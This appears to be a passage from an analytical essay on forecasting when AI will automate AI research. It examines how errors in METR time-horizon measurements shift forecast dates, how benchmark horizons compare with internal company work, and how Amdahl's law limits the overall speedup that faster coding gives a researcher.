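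### Errors in the level and in the rate

Suppose a measured horizon is always k times the real one. It then reaches any target log₂ k doublings too early. If d is the doubling time, the forecast date is too early by

$$\Delta = d \log_2 k$$

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an overstatement by a factor of 2 makes the forecast 3.6 months too early, and one by a factor of 20 makes it about 16 months too early. Several of the known disagreements about measurement can be converted in the same way:

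| Possible overstatement | k | Forecast too early by |
|---|---|---|
| Human times are too long by the typical spread between people | 2.3 | 4 months |
| Tests accept patches that maintainers would reject, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6 | 10 months |
| The forecaster uses easily checked projects in place of METR's tasks | 20 | 16 months |
| Benchmark tasks are easier than research work inside OpenAI | 33 | 18 months |

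The first factor comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. The error could go in either direction, so it could also make the forecast too late. The second is the difference between 50 minutes and 8 minutes that METR found when it compared tests with maintainers' decisions. The third is Greenblatt's estimate, and the last comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026).

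Recall of published fixes would have a smaller effect than any of these. In the illustration with a four-hour horizon, if a quarter of the passes at every task length came from recall, the top of the range for recent models on SWE-bench Verified, then without those passes the agent's success rate would fall to 50% on tasks of about two and a half hours. The forecast would move two and a half months later. The change would be larger if the success rate fell more slowly with task length. But METR keeps some of its tasks private, so its horizons probably depend less on recall than SWE-bench scores do.

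A constant error in the measured horizon may not affect the forecast date if the forecaster has set the target on the same inflated scale. Someone who watches an agent with a measured horizon of 12 hours struggle with real projects might reasonably require a measured horizon of several years before calling an agent an Automated Coder. Lowering the measured horizon but not the target would then count the same problem twice.

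An overstatement that grows is more serious. If k itself doubles every D months, the real doubling time d follows from the measured one, m:

$$\frac{1}{d} = \frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{D}$$

Suppose the measured horizon doubles every 3.6 months, but the factor by which leaked answers or narrow training inflate it doubles every 18 months. The real doubling time is then 4.5 months. A forecast that uses the measured doubling time would be about six months too early for a target seven doublings away, and nearly eleven months too early for one twelve doublings away, even if today's measurement is exactly right. The error grows with the distance to the target, whereas a constant overstatement would make every forecast too early by the same amount.

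So far, the rate looks more reliable than the level in some respects. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Remembered fixes also don't seem to have exaggerated the growth in SWE-bench scores, because older models relied on them more than newer ones did. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could distort both the rate and the level.

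The recent acceleration in AI progress may partly reflect training aimed at easily checked work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all focused mostly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no similar acceleration, though there was too little earlier data to be confident. If research judgement is still improving at the old rate, forecasts that extend the faster trend will give dates that are too early for research tasks that depend on judgement.

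### Is the gap with real work growing?

Naam argues that something like this is already happening. He compared data that OpenAI and Google published about AI on their own internal work with horizons that other forecasters had estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the forecasters' estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model in September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasters had predicted.

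Greenblatt's impression in the spring was very different. He thought horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap wasn't growing rapidly. Some of the disagreement may come from the success rate, since Greenblatt mostly discusses 50% horizons and Naam uses 80%. The 80% figure is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as described. If a quarter of a company's tasks lack necessary information or are impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 75% of the company's tasks, so it would have no 80% horizon.

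Naam's comparison also uses converted scores instead of horizons that METR measured, and it includes little data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead. A few months of internal data can't establish a long-term rate. Still, these forecasts are about work inside AI companies, so if the gap keeps growing as companies publish more data, forecasters should give more weight to the slower trend.

### Faster coding and the rest of the job

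Even a correct date for an Automated Coder isn't a date for automated research. If AI makes a share s of the work u times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/u}$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Kwa's term 1/(1 − f) is the same formula for tasks that AI makes almost instant. These values are illustrative:

| Share of work sped up | Twice as fast | 20 times as fast | Instant |
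|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 10.3 | 20.0 |

If programming is half of a researcher's work, the uplift of 20 that Kokotajlo gives for an Automated Coder makes the researcher less than twice as fast overall, and even instant coding would barely help further. Like the strictest version of Kwa's calculation for Anthropic, the formula assumes that extra code can't replace other work, so the real gain could be larger.

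Cotra reaches a much higher figure for Anthropic by working backwards from METR's result. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra notes that models improve through both better algorithms and more computing for training. To double the pace of overall progress without faster growth in computing, algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to become faster by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to around 10 because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally reported an uplift of about 12.

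The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Kwa's model gives labour much less weight, with an exponent of at most 0.35, compared with 0.5 in Cotra's calculation. With an exponent of 0.35, labour would have to increase about 7 to 23 times to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. The lower values in Kwa's range would require a far larger increase, which is hard to believe. So either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or something other than AI assistance caused much of the acceleration.

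In the table, a researcher becomes ten times as fast only when AI makes about 95% of the work 20 times as fast. If Cotra's uplift of 10 is right, AI must already help with much more than programming, or extra code must substitute effectively for other work. In either case, coding benchmarks would be a poor guide to the total effect, because they measure only part of what has changed.

Tom Davidson, another forecaster, considers the METR assessment strong evidence that full automation of AI research is nearer. But in *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson only moderately changes the estimated probability that progress would then keep accelerating by itself. A doubling of speed from extra labour counts against the view that a shortage of computing would prevent any large acceleration, but a shortage could still matter later, when many more automated researchers compete for the same processors.

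### What each kind of test can contribute to a forecast

Amdahl's law offers a useful way to compare the tests because it separates the share of work that AI speeds up from the size of the speedup on that share. Coding benchmarks mostly give evidence about the speedup on work that AI already does well, while tests of experimental work and judgement give evidence about whether the share can grow.

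| Evidence | What a forecaster can infer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public issues | Agents can make small, clearly specified changes to well-known code | Skill in unfamiliar code, and further progress now that the best scores are near the maximum |
| Private code and newer issues | Much of that skill carries over to code and fixes the model hasn't seen, including the kind of code an AI company keeps private | Whether lower scores come from lost recall, harder tasks or faulty tests |
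| Newly written tasks and whole-program rebuilds | AI could take over large engineering projects when the result is cheap to check | How much research can be divided into such projects, and whether AI can supply new ideas |
| Research-replication and optimisation suites | Agents can run experiments and improve a known measure within a budget, so AI may speed up more than coding | Whether the agent can choose a worthwhile question or find a method that works elsewhere |
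| Judgement tests | AI could take over some choices between experiments, especially where results arrive quickly | Choices without a clear score, and the ability to propose the best idea in the first place |
| Measured uplift | How much AI speeds up people or a whole company, including stages that no benchmark covers | Which stages became faster, how much of the change AI caused, and how long the trend will last |
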